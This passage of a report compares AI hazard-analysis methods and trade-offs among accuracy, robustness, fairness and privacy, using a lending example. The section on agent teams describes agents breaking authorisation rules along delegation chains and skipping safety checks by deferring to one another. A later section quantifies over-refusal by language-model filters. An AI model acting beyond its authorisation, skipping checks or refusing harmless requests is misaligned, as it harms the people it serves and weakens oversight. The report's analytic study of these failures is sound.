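Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to a demonstration tool that generates images from text. They examined three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters that block unsuitable prompts and pictures, and using the tool to draft a film storyboard. The lead author carried out one FMEA and one STPA for each stage and spent 10 to 12 hours on each. The analyses used material from workshops with 15 artists, interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated such models, and published documents.

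| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals mean little because failure modes and unsafe control actions are different units, and because the researchers left out parts of each stage. For example, the FMEA covered three of the seven steps in the artist's work.

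With both methods, the analyst found that a filter for non-English text could delete new English words. These words often come from marginalised groups, so a model trained on the filtered data could work poorly for artists from those groups. Rismani and colleagues had not seen this problem widely discussed before.

Using STPA also revealed problems in how teams work together. The team responsible for ethical requirements might send them too late for the product team to build the filters, which could result in training data that is poor in quality, harmful or lacking in diversity. In another scenario, the product team adjusts the image model but never sees the results from the filter that checks the images.

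The FMEA findings often pointed more directly to a particular piece of software. One was that a prompt filter might work on English but miss Arabic written in Latin letters, so an engineer would know which program to check. A manager who learns that requirements arrive late knows which two teams to bring together, but not which filters were affected.

In STPA, a control action is unsafe only if it can lead to a hazard, so every unsafe control action is linked to at least one hazard by definition. Rismani and colleagues nevertheless take this link, which they note for all 22 unsafe control actions in the data stage, as a sign that STPA captures how hazards connect.

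The study had one lead analyst, so it cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person. An analyst who has just spent ten hours on an FMEA of the filters will bring that knowledge to the STPA, which could explain some of the overlap. Three co-authors commented on the analyses but did not repeat them independently. In the study of two real hiring processes, two researchers working separately found fewer than half of the hazards in common, so a second analyst could have changed either list considerably. The FMEA and STPA researchers compared their findings with published work but could not check how many of the predicted failures would occur. Their study is reasonable evidence that the two methods lead an analyst to different failures, but it does not establish which one uncovers more.

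### From interviews to a guideline

Most of the same researchers had already interviewed practitioners about both methods. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) gives the full account of those 30 interviews, mentioned earlier, which took place at six companies between June and August 2022. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Discussion of each method then lasted about ten minutes, so the answers are first impressions.

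Participants liked the structure of both methods. They thought FMEA gave them no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system, whereas STPA began with the people who could suffer a loss. But some doubted that arrows for control and feedback could represent social relations accurately. They also wondered how either method would work on a general-purpose model with no defined application.

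The larger obstacle lay within the companies themselves. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at", and others expected STPA to need more training and more coordination between teams. Many already knew something like FMEA. A research scientist had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire system, which STPA requires in its second step. A lender with the same difficulty might learn a good deal just from trying to diagram its own system.

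Rismani, Dobbe and Moon later adapted STPA in a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They developed it from three cases: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses, and the text-to-image tool. PHASE changes each step of STPA to some extent:

- Losses include harms such as reduced privacy or creativity, as well as injury and poor performance.
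- System boundaries enclose the processes of developing and using a model, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns.
- The same component can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another.
- Unsafe control actions include design mistakes and poor coordination between teams, as well as malfunctions.
- Loss scenarios include changes over time, such as retraining or wider use that outpaces existing safeguards.

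According to the job description, the lender's reviewer decides what happens to the model's refusals. But if the lender required a written justification for every override and none for a confirmation, and judged the reviewer by the number of files completed, the model's output would largely determine the reviewer's decisions. A diagram based on the job description would not show this change in roles.

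In the sepsis case, an audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy even though doctors made wrong diagnoses because they trusted or misread its alerts. An analyst who follows PHASE traces such a harm back through the control structure. The cause may be missing feedback between the data team and the model's developers, a deficiency in the model's training, a doctor's misunderstanding of the alerts, or some combination. To determine which of these caused a particular misdiagnosis, the hospital would still need records of the model's output and the doctor's actions.

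Rismani and colleagues tried the guideline with students on a graduate course and then improved it, but they have not tested whether it reduces harm. They acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, and recommend that several people do the analysis and compare their lists. None of the three cases involved an AI agent.

### Teams of AI agents

Agents are a demanding test for these methods because they exchange data and instructions with other software and with one another. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 385 faults from 40 software projects for building or running agents. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch in data formats, where one component produces data that another cannot use. Changes in outside software that a project depended on caused another 21.9%, so about half of the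 faults arose between two pieces of software.

This supports Khlaaf's concern about examining parts in isolation, but it also suggests that many failures between components have a precise location. The study drew its sample from closed problem reports and accepted code changes, which would rarely include failures that nobody could trace to a piece of code, so it probably understates how common those failures are.

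Delegation can cause these less traceable failures. Pan and colleagues cite experiments where agents in some hierarchies broke authorisation rules more often as the delegation chain grew longer, even when they completed more of their tasks. Suppose an applicant allows the lender to ask an employer how often it pays wages. One agent tells a second to "confirm the employment details", the second tells a third to "resolve any doubts about the applicant", and the third asks the employer about sick leave. Each instruction resembles the one before it, but the last request invades the applicant's privacy. Pan and colleagues recommend checking every consequential action against the original authorisation, which would have stopped the third agent.

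Agents that share a duty might also leave it to one another. The radiotherapy experts scored a failure of this kind among hospital staff, in which each person silently leaves responsibility to others. Pan and colleagues note that agents in groups can follow the majority or defer to authority, so one agent might assume, without confirming, that another has done a safety check.

Analysts using FMEA could write "skips the check" in the row for each agent. But if an agent checks reliably when tested alone and stops once it works with other agents, tests of individual agents will not reveal the cause. In an STPA diagram, the analysts would see that several controllers have the same duty and could assign that duty to one of them.

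### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

An organisation may add agents to get more checks. Suppose the lender has three agents examine every provisional approval, and each misses 10% of the wrongful ones. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss a wrongful approval with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose the agents use the same model, and that it cannot recognise 8% of wrongful approvals, perhaps because they involve an unfamiliar type of forged payslip. All three agents miss these. Each agent independently misses about 2.2% of the other 92%, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. The probability that all three miss a wrongful approval is then 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022³, or about 8%.

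| Agents checking | Missed per 1,000 wrongful approvals, independent mistakes | Missed per 1,000, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 1 | 80 |

With the shared blind spot, the third agent adds almost nothing, and the lender misses 80 times as many wrongful approvals as it expected. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem, because each has a 10% miss rate whether or not they share a blind spot.

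Multiplying success rates can also make a system look less reliable than it is. If three agents have to complete consecutive steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, multiplying gives 73%. If their failures follow the pattern above, the true rate is about 86%, because the agents tend to fail on the same cases. Correlated failures are therefore harmful when agents back one another up, but they can help when every agent has to succeed.

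Pan and colleagues report that agents sharing a model have a strong tendency to fail together, and they warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence that the agents fail independently. The lender could get such evidence by giving all three agents the same 1,000 known bad applications and counting how many all three approve. It could reduce shared failures by having one agent check bank statements instead of payslips.

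The same mistake can arise over time. A footnote in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects phishing, or fraudulent messages. If 100 attempts fail, the attackers learn from them before the next, so an analyst who treats every attempt as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

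### Khlaaf's alternative: a stated operating domain

Khlaaf proposes that assessors first state the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Engineers of self-driving vehicles call this an operational design domain. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm, so an assessment of "the car" in general would mean little. Khlaaf extends the idea to other AI systems with five categories, which the lender could fill in like this:

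| Category | Entries for the lender |
|---|---|
| Application | Personal loans |
| Users and agents | Applicants, past borrowers, the reviewer, the data team |
| Vector (where a hazard can enter) | Training data, input data, model, interface, maintenance |
| Protected characteristics | Age, sex, disability, race, religion, migration status |
| Assets | Personal data, money, software |

The assessors check combinations of entries for hazards. Combining input data with migration status could lead them to the blank credit histories, and combining training data with migration status could lead them to the faulty default label. In one of Khlaaf's own examples, which combines training data with race, a skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresent some groups may miss cancer on darker skin.

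This is a systematic way to look for interactions, but it takes a lot of work. The lender's table contains 360 combinations (4 × 5 × 6 × 3) for one application. A general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for every intended use, which answers the practitioners' question about such models but requires considerable effort.

A stated domain can also prevent harm before anyone has found the fault. The lender could restrict the model to applicants with at least two years of domestic credit history and send everyone else to the reviewer. The model could then no longer penalize applicants for a blank history, even if nobody knew that it did so. But recent immigrants might wait longer for a decision, and the reviewer's own habits would matter more. Some limits are also hard to enforce. A recession may change how often people default, but no single application shows that one has begun.

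Khlaaf ranks hazards by combining severity with likelihood but does not explain how to estimate likelihood, because predicting how often a model will fail is still an open problem. The lender would therefore have a long list of hazards but no dependable order for addressing them.

### Tracing a pathway to harm

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely a chain of events is and how much harm it would do. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme and is now common in nuclear power. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) observes that STPA provides causal pathways but does not estimate their likelihood or harm.

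Engineers can assess an electricity network by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that this does not work well for modern AI. A neural network does not divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers did not anticipate.

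In the method designed by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors start with aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and the actions its surroundings allow. They trace how these could lead to harm through other AI systems, the immediate environment and wider society. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The method is intended for general-purpose AI and harms to society, so a loan system is a modest use of it.

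A pathway can account for connected failures if each estimate depends on the steps before it. For the weekly-pay fault, the lender would replace the reviewer's overall miss rate of 80% with the miss rate for refusals caused by this fault. If that rate were 95%, the estimate of wrongful refusals after review would rise from 1.2% to about 1.4% of applications. Touzet and colleagues count such dependencies among the main difficulties in estimating AI risk and find that published work tends to overlook them.

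Wide probability ranges accurately reflect scarce data, but the uncertainty grows with each step in a failure pathway. If each of three steps has a conditional probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the probability of the whole pathway is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. A lender could use this range to set aside a remote danger, but not to choose between two repairs that affect the same pathway.

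### How precisely each method locates a failure

The 200 extra defaults that followed the higher threshold are a useful case for comparison, because no component caused them alone.

| Method | What an analyst would probably report | What the lender would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Nothing, or that the reviewer fails to catch bad loans | That the reviewer never sees approvals |
| STPA | The manager sets the threshold without default figures | How many defaults the missing feedback causes |
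| Operational design domain | The lender approves applicants in a range of risk where it has little experience | Why the lender went beyond that experience |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | A higher threshold leads to unaffordable debt, with a likelihood band | Which step to change, unless the pathway includes the missing feedback |

FMEA gives the most exact location when a component is defective, but here it could lead the lender to blame and retrain a reviewer who has done nothing wrong. STPA is less exact because it identifies a missing connection between two parts of the organisation instead of a line of code, but that is usually specific enough to act on. A stated operating domain identifies the conditions under which harm becomes likely, but only roughly where it enters the system. Probabilistic risk assessment is the least precise about location, but it gives an idea of how much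 each pathway matters.

The lender can recover some precision by testing a connection the way it tests a component. It could show the manager the past year's default figures, broken down by estimated risk, and see whether the manager still chose a threshold of 30%. If not, the missing feedback was probably a failure point. But each connection added to the replacement test doubles the number of possible versions, so five components and two connections would make 128. The lender needs the STPA diagram to decide which versions to try.

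Rismani and colleagues recommend starting STPA before FMEA, because changing how the parts of a system interact is often harder than changing a part. The lender could then give the handovers in the diagram their own rows in the FMEA. Adding an arrow from the repayment records to the manager would take little work before launch. Two years later, the manager might have targets that depend on the number of loans approved, and therefore good reason to resist the change.

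## How improving one characteristic can worsen another

Repairing a failure point that an assessor has found can worsen another characteristic. For example, restoring missing credit histories makes a lender's system fairer to recent immigrants, but it can weaken their privacy because the lender then holds more personal data. This can happen even when engineers carry out the repair perfectly, because two characteristics can require opposite changes to the same component.

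### Ten interactions between characteristics

Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, collected published findings on how six characteristics affect one another: accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. They left out accountability because it is hard to quantify and closely tied to transparency. Their catalogue has ten entries:

| Characteristics | Usual relation | What happens |
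|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Depends on the data | Training on deliberately altered examples can raise accuracy when data are scarce, but tends to lower it when data are plentiful |
| Accuracy and fairness | Conflict | Fairness constraints usually lower overall accuracy |
| Accuracy and privacy | Mostly conflict | Added noise and smaller datasets lower accuracy |
| Accuracy and explainability | Often conflict | Developers may choose a model that is easier to explain but less accurate |
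| Fairness and robustness | Depends on the method | Training against attacks can widen gaps between groups, while training a text model to ignore swapped gender words can narrow them |
| Fairness and privacy | Mostly conflict | Privacy noise harms small groups more |
| Fairness and transparency | Mostly support | Disclosure exposes unfairness, though it can also help people game the system |
| Privacy and robustness | Support | One training method can serve both |
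| Transparency and explainability | Support | Documentation that explains a system can also go into public disclosures |
| Transparency with privacy and robustness | Conflict | Details of a system help attackers identify people or make the system malfunction |

The catalogue is a useful checklist, but it gives the direction of each effect and not its size. Six characteristics form 15 pairs, and the catalogue covers 11. One missing pair is explainability and privacy, which matters to any lender that explains why it refuses loans.

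Some entries are also less settled than they look. Researchers still dispute whether interpretable models have to be less accurate. Sanderson and colleagues write that fairness provisions never improve accuracy under any definition of fairness. That claim is too strong. Under one of their own definitions, the fairest model has the lowest error rates for the most individuals, so fairness and accuracy rise together. Restoring the lender's missing credit histories would probably also improve both. The conflict arises mainly when engineers constrain a model without giving it better data.

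### When two measures of fairness conflict

Improving fairness by one measure can worsen it by another. ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, ratings that are equally reliable for both will have different error rates for each.

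The argument uses four quantities. In the lender's terms, and leaving out the reviewer, they are:

- Base rate (*p*): the share of a group's applicants who would default.
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV): the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
- False negative rate (FNR): the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves.
- False positive rate (FPR): the share of applicants who would repay but whom the lender refuses.

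Northpointe compared precision, and a tool with equal precision across groups satisfies "predictive parity". ProPublica compared the two error rates, and a tool that equalises both has "error rate balance". For a group of *N* applicants, the four quantities are related as follows:

1. The number who would default is *pN*. The lender refuses (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them, and these refusals are correct.
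2. Correct refusals make up a share PPV of all refusals, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongful refusals for every correct one. The number of wrongful refusals is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × *pN*.
3. The number who would repay is (1 − *p*)*N*. Dividing the wrongful refusals by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose both groups have a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2. This example uses base rates much higher than a real lender would accept so that the effect is easy to see.

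| | Group A (*p* = 0.5) | Group B (*p* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly refused | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly refused | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, 80% of refusals are correct, but a creditworthy applicant from group A is four times as likely to be refused as one from the other group.

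The lender could lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, but then either the share of refusals that were correct (precision) or the share of defaulters refused would differ between the groups. If it still refused 80% of group A's defaulters, it would need a more accurate model for group A, and 94% of that group's refusals would be correct, compared with 80% of group B's. If it instead kept precision at 80%, it would have to approve 80% of group A's defaulters, up from 20%, and many of them would take on debts they could not repay.

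Chouldechova checked the pattern on 6,150 defendants from Broward County whom COMPAS scored in 2013 and 2014. Among them, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Precision was about equal for the two groups when "high risk" meant a score of 4 or more out of ten, but the error rates differed at every cut-off. If precision and false negative rates were equal, the difference in reoffending rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The rest of the near-doubling is consistent with ProPublica's other finding, that COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

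The conflict does not depend on having a cut-off. Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated, so that among people in each group with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% reoffend.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score, *x*, in both groups.
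- People who do reoffend have the same average score, *y*, in both groups.

Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the equation gives *x* = 1 − *y* for one group and *x* = (1 − *y*)/4 for the other. Both hold only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means every prediction is perfect. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

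These results take the base rates as given, but a faulty label can distort those rates. The lender's records counted immigrants who paid late as defaulters, which inflated that group's base rate. An assessor who accepted the recorded rate would treat part of the gap as mathematically unavoidable when it came from a labeling error the lender could fix.

### Why robustness can lower accuracy

An image classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail when someone changes each pixel slightly. Developers defend against this with adversarial training, in which they repeatedly search for the small changes most likely to cause the model to make mistakes and train it to give the right answer anyway. "Standard accuracy" is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, and "robust accuracy" is the share that stay correct when an attacker may alter every input within a set limit.

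Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the two can conflict however much training data a developer has. Their proof concerns artificial data with the following structure:

- Each example belongs to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with equal probability.
- One strong feature equals the correct label with probability *p*, for example 95%, and otherwise equals the opposite label.
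- A large number *d* of weak features each lean only slightly towards the correct label. Each is a random number with variance 1 and an average of *η* times the label, where *η* is small.
- An attacker can change every feature by up to *ε*, where *ε* is at least 2*η*.

A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of 10,000 of them, with *η* = 0.03, has the correct sign more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts each one by 0.06 toward the wrong sign makes the average wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so its original value is still clear after such a small change.

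The theorem applies to every classifier on these data. If standard accuracy is at least 1 − *δ*, robust accuracy is at most *p*/(1 − *p*) × *δ*, which is 19*δ* when *p* is 0.95.

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

Counting 1,000 typical examples shows where the 19% comes from. The strong feature is wrong in 50 of them. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes ten mistakes, so it gets at least 40 of those 50 right, which it can do only by relying on the weak features over the strong one. The attacker now reverses the weak features in the other 950 examples, so each looks exactly like an example from the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, which now gives the wrong answer, so it gets at most 20% of the 950 right, or 190 examples.

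The result depends on the strong feature being imperfect and the attacker being able to reverse all the weak ones. Other data may not have this structure, so the theorem does not prove that every robust model must lose accuracy. At a lender, the strong feature might be a verified repayment history, and the weak ones thousands of small details such as the wording of an application. A model that used those details could be very accurate until applicants learned which wording gets approved.

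In tests on real images, robust models have also been less accurate than ordinary ones, although the gap has changed over time. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and found that adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5% while raising robust accuracy from zero to 43.5%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected results for 186 robust models published up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% standard accuracy, about the same standard accuracy as the ordinary model from 2020. But ordinary models had also improved, and the best reached 99.5%.

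A comparison with the best ordinary model exaggerates the cost of robustness, because that model may also have a better design. Bunzel therefore compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design:

| Test | Robust models | Average standard accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on the change to each pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
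| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

About half the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Among the exact matches alone, the average losses range from 4 to 14 points. One ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, so the averages describe what usually happens, and an individual model can lose less.

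How much standard accuracy a model loses in becoming more robust also depends on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) concerns models that identify where a photograph was taken. The paper's new method produced robust scores of 47.3% and 55.3% on two models while losing at most five points of standard accuracy. Plain adversarial training always lost more than five points. It eventually reached higher robust scores, of 56.1% and 58.3%, but it overtook the new method only after losing 13 or 14 points of standard accuracy.

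### How privacy noise affects small groups

A model can reveal information about the people in its training data, even if nobody outside the organisation ever sees the data. Differential privacy limits this by making sure that no single person's record has much influence on the result. Formally, a randomised training procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

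P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Here *ε* (unrelated to the attacker's limit above) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure, often one in a million. If a result has a 10% probability without a borrower's record and *δ* is negligible, adding the record can raise that probability to at most 16% when *ε* is 0.5 and 27% when *ε* is 1. When *ε* is 10, the formula allows any probability up to 100%. These limits are for the worst case, so the actual leak may be much smaller, but a high *ε* gives little formal assurance.

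Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how a model learns. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which shows how to adjust the model to reduce its error on that example. The private version adds two steps:

1. Clipping. The software shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no example can change the model too much.
2. Noise. It adds random numbers to the sum of the clipped gradients, so that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular example was present.

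Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, 2019) tested how differential privacy affects small groups, using images of handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 examples of each of the other digits. They then compared the 8s with the 2s, which the model rarely confuses with 8s.

| Training | Accuracy on the rare 8s | Accuracy on the common 2s |
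|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Private, with clipping and noise (*ε* about 6) | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, and the large loss came from combining them. A training batch of 256 pictures contained about 28 examples of each common digit but only two or three 8s. If each clipped gradient has length 1 and all the gradients for a digit point the same way, a common digit pulls the model with a strength of about 28 and the 8s with a strength of about 2.3. The noise in any direction is typically about 0.8, so it barely affects the pull of a common digit but can overwhelm that of the 8s.

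Clipping also shortened the gradients for the 8s more than those for the common digits. Examples that a model has not learned well produce larger errors and therefore longer gradients. Late in private training, the average gradient was about 110 long for the 8s and 11 for the common digits, so clipping both to a length of 1 removed 99% of the gradient for the 8s and 91% for the common digits. With clipping alone, the model could still learn the 8s slowly over many batches, and when noise was added without clipping, the gradients for the 8s were long enough to outweigh it.

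Overall accuracy would not reflect most of this damage. If 8s made up 1% of the digits in use and accuracy on every other digit fell by one point, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points.

The same study found larger losses for darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of 30,000 training images in a test of gender classification. But group size was not the only influence, since the private model still recognised reptiles well even though they were fairly rare in a set of nature photographs. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) describes the influence of a group's closeness to the decision boundary. At the lender, noise that raises every estimate by five percentage points does not change the decision for an applicant at 12%, but an applicant at 18% is refused. The same noise will do more harm to a group with many members just under the 20% threshold, whatever the group's size.

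Later research supports the general pattern but finds that the losses vary greatly. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviews 74 studies, and the table gives four of the results it reports. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 50% is no better than chance.

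| Data and measure | No added privacy | Weaker privacy | Stronger privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 89.7% | 87.4% (*ε* = 7.9) | 84.0% (*ε* = 0.5) |
| Abdominal CT scans, AUC | 99.7% | 99.3% (*ε* = 8) | 92.0% (*ε* = 0.5) |
| Speech disorders, accuracy | 99.1% | 95.3% (*ε* = 7.5) | 88.3% (*ε* = 0.9) |
| Skin images, accuracy | 69.1% | 61.2% (*ε* = 10) | 43.0% (*ε* = 3) |

A hospital could reasonably accept a loss of 0.4 points on CT scans, but a loss of 26 points on skin images would be hard to justify. Mohammadi and colleagues also found unequal losses across demographic groups, although most of the studies did not check for them. The total loss on chest X-rays therefore gives little information about which patients are affected.

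In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) examined group size more directly. They trained image generators on two collections of faces, used the generated faces to train classifiers, and tested the classifiers on real photographs. In one of four settings, rarer groups lost more accuracy, with a strong correlation of −0.73. The other three settings showed almost no correlation.

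Two of those three settings used very strong privacy (*ε* = 1), and the classifiers' AUC fell to 55% and 51%. When a model is close to guessing for everyone, differences between groups can disappear because there is little accuracy left to lose. The remaining setting is better evidence against a simple rule about group size because the classifiers still worked fairly well, with an AUC of 79%. Performance dropped sharply for some common attributes, such as smiling and eyeglasses. Archbold and colleagues suggest that noise easily hides attributes that occupy a small part of a face.

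If the lender adopted differential privacy, it would protect past borrowers' data but make predictions about future applicants less accurate. Recent immigrants would be at particular risk because few of them appear in the training records and their credit histories are often incomplete. The lender would need to measure recent immigrants' approval rate separately before and after the change.

### What an explanation can reveal

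Explaining a decision to an applicant also reveals information about the model. Suppose the lender's model calculated a score as a weighted sum of four fields plus a constant. Someone who saw only scores would need five well-chosen applications to work out the four weights and the constant. If they also saw how much each field contributed to the score, one application could be enough. Real models are more complicated, but explanations still reveal more about them than decisions alone.

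Steinle cites research on two attacks that exploit explanations. In model extraction, the attacker uses the model's answers to build a working copy of it. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model to work out private information. For example, someone who knew most of a past borrower's record could try different values for a missing field and see which best fits the model's behaviour. Inversion works best when the model has partly memorised its training data. Explanations help the attacker by showing which fields to change and in which direction, and an attacker with a copy of the model can make any number of attempts without the lender noticing.

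Some explanations reveal records directly. If a service justified a refusal by showing three similar borrowers who defaulted, the explanation would be easy to understand, but an applicant from a small town might recognise one of them. The lender's service reveals much less because it names only the few fields that raised the estimate most, but this makes it less useful to an applicant who wants to know how large a change would be enough to get approved.

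Differential privacy can limit some of the leaks of past borrowers' data through a lender's explanations. If the lender trains the model with differential privacy and computes explanations from the model alone, the privacy guarantee for past borrowers covers the explanations too. It would not cover explanations that retrieve old records. The noise added for privacy could make decisions less accurate for small groups, so a lender that offers detailed explanations and protects its past borrowers may end up with a less fair system.

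Keeping the system secret is not a reliable alternative. Sanderson and colleagues compare it to "security through obscurity", the much-criticised practice of protecting software by hiding its code. They suggest varying how much detail people get by how much the organisation trusts them. An outside auditor could then inspect the lender's training procedure, while applicants saw only the reasons for their own refusals.

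### Safety and usefulness in language models

Developers want language models to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, but the two can look alike. A question about which cleaning products produce toxic gas may come from a worried parent or from someone who wants to hurt people. A filter that relies only on the text will sometimes block the parent's question, and a stricter filter will do so more often.

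The base rate matters here as much as it does in lending. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its developer compares two settings of a filter. The figures are invented:

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 950 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 |
| Harmless requests stopped | 9,990 of 999,000 (1%) | 49,950 of 999,000 (5%) |
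| Share of stopped requests that were harmless | 91% | 98% |

The strict setting stops 40 more harmful requests than the lenient one, but also 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 wrongful refusals for each additional harmful request stopped. That may be worthwhile to prevent a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but not to prevent an insulting poem. A developer could easily miss the problem in testing, because on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99% of the requests that the lenient setting stopped would be harmful.

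A service can also send suspicious requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes safeguards on Claude Fable 5 that do this for some requests. A person whose harmless request triggers such a safeguard still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. If a weaker answer were worth 80% of a full one, sending the 9,990 harmless requests in the example to the weaker model would lose users about as much value as 2,000 refusals. That smaller loss could justify a stricter filter. This protects people only if the weaker model cannot give dangerous help itself.

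A filter leaves the main model unchanged, but safety training alters it and can affect its other abilities. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports this side effect in vision-language models, which connect images with text. Standard adversarial training made the models more resistant to manipulated images but severely reduced their performance on ordinary tasks. The paper's own method, which uses far less training data, avoided most of that loss. However, resisting manipulated images is a different skill from refusing dangerous requests, so the result does not show how much ability a language model loses when it learns to refuse.

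An assessor can examine a filter more easily than a refusal the model learned in training. The assessor can switch the filter off, send the same requests again and count how many answers improve. Doing the same for safety training requires a copy of the model from before that training, which a company that buys access to a model will rarely have.

### When characteristics support each other

Robustness can make a model easier to explain. Tsipras and colleagues examined which pixels most affected the predictions of ordinary and robust image models. The important pixels followed edges and other features that people notice in the robust models, but looked like random noise in the ordinary ones. When the researchers altered pictures enough to fool a robust model, the altered pictures often looked to people like the class the model wrongly predicted.

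Artificial data from Tsipras and colleagues suggest why a robust classifier can be easier to explain. The ordinary classifier combines thousands of weak features, while the robust one relies on the single strong feature, so an accurate explanation of it can be very short. The evidence from real images is less certain. Tsipras and colleagues describe those experiments as exploratory, and they judged the pictures by eye without testing whether the patterns helped anyone understand or predict a model's decisions.

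Two characteristics that support each other can still weaken a third. The robust classifier in the artificial example is easier to explain, but its accuracy is 95% instead of more than 99%. Steinle cites evidence that fairness often declines when developers improve robustness or explainability. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, hold that fairness and privacy often reinforce each other but conflict when the loss of accuracy falls mainly on sensitive groups. They also hold that causal models can soften such conflicts.

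If the lender removed the wording of applications from its model and relied more on verified repayment histories, applicants might find it harder to manipulate the model, and the explanation service could give reasons that they recognised. But recent immigrants with blank histories would have even less to show that they would repay.

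## Whether these trade-offs can be avoided

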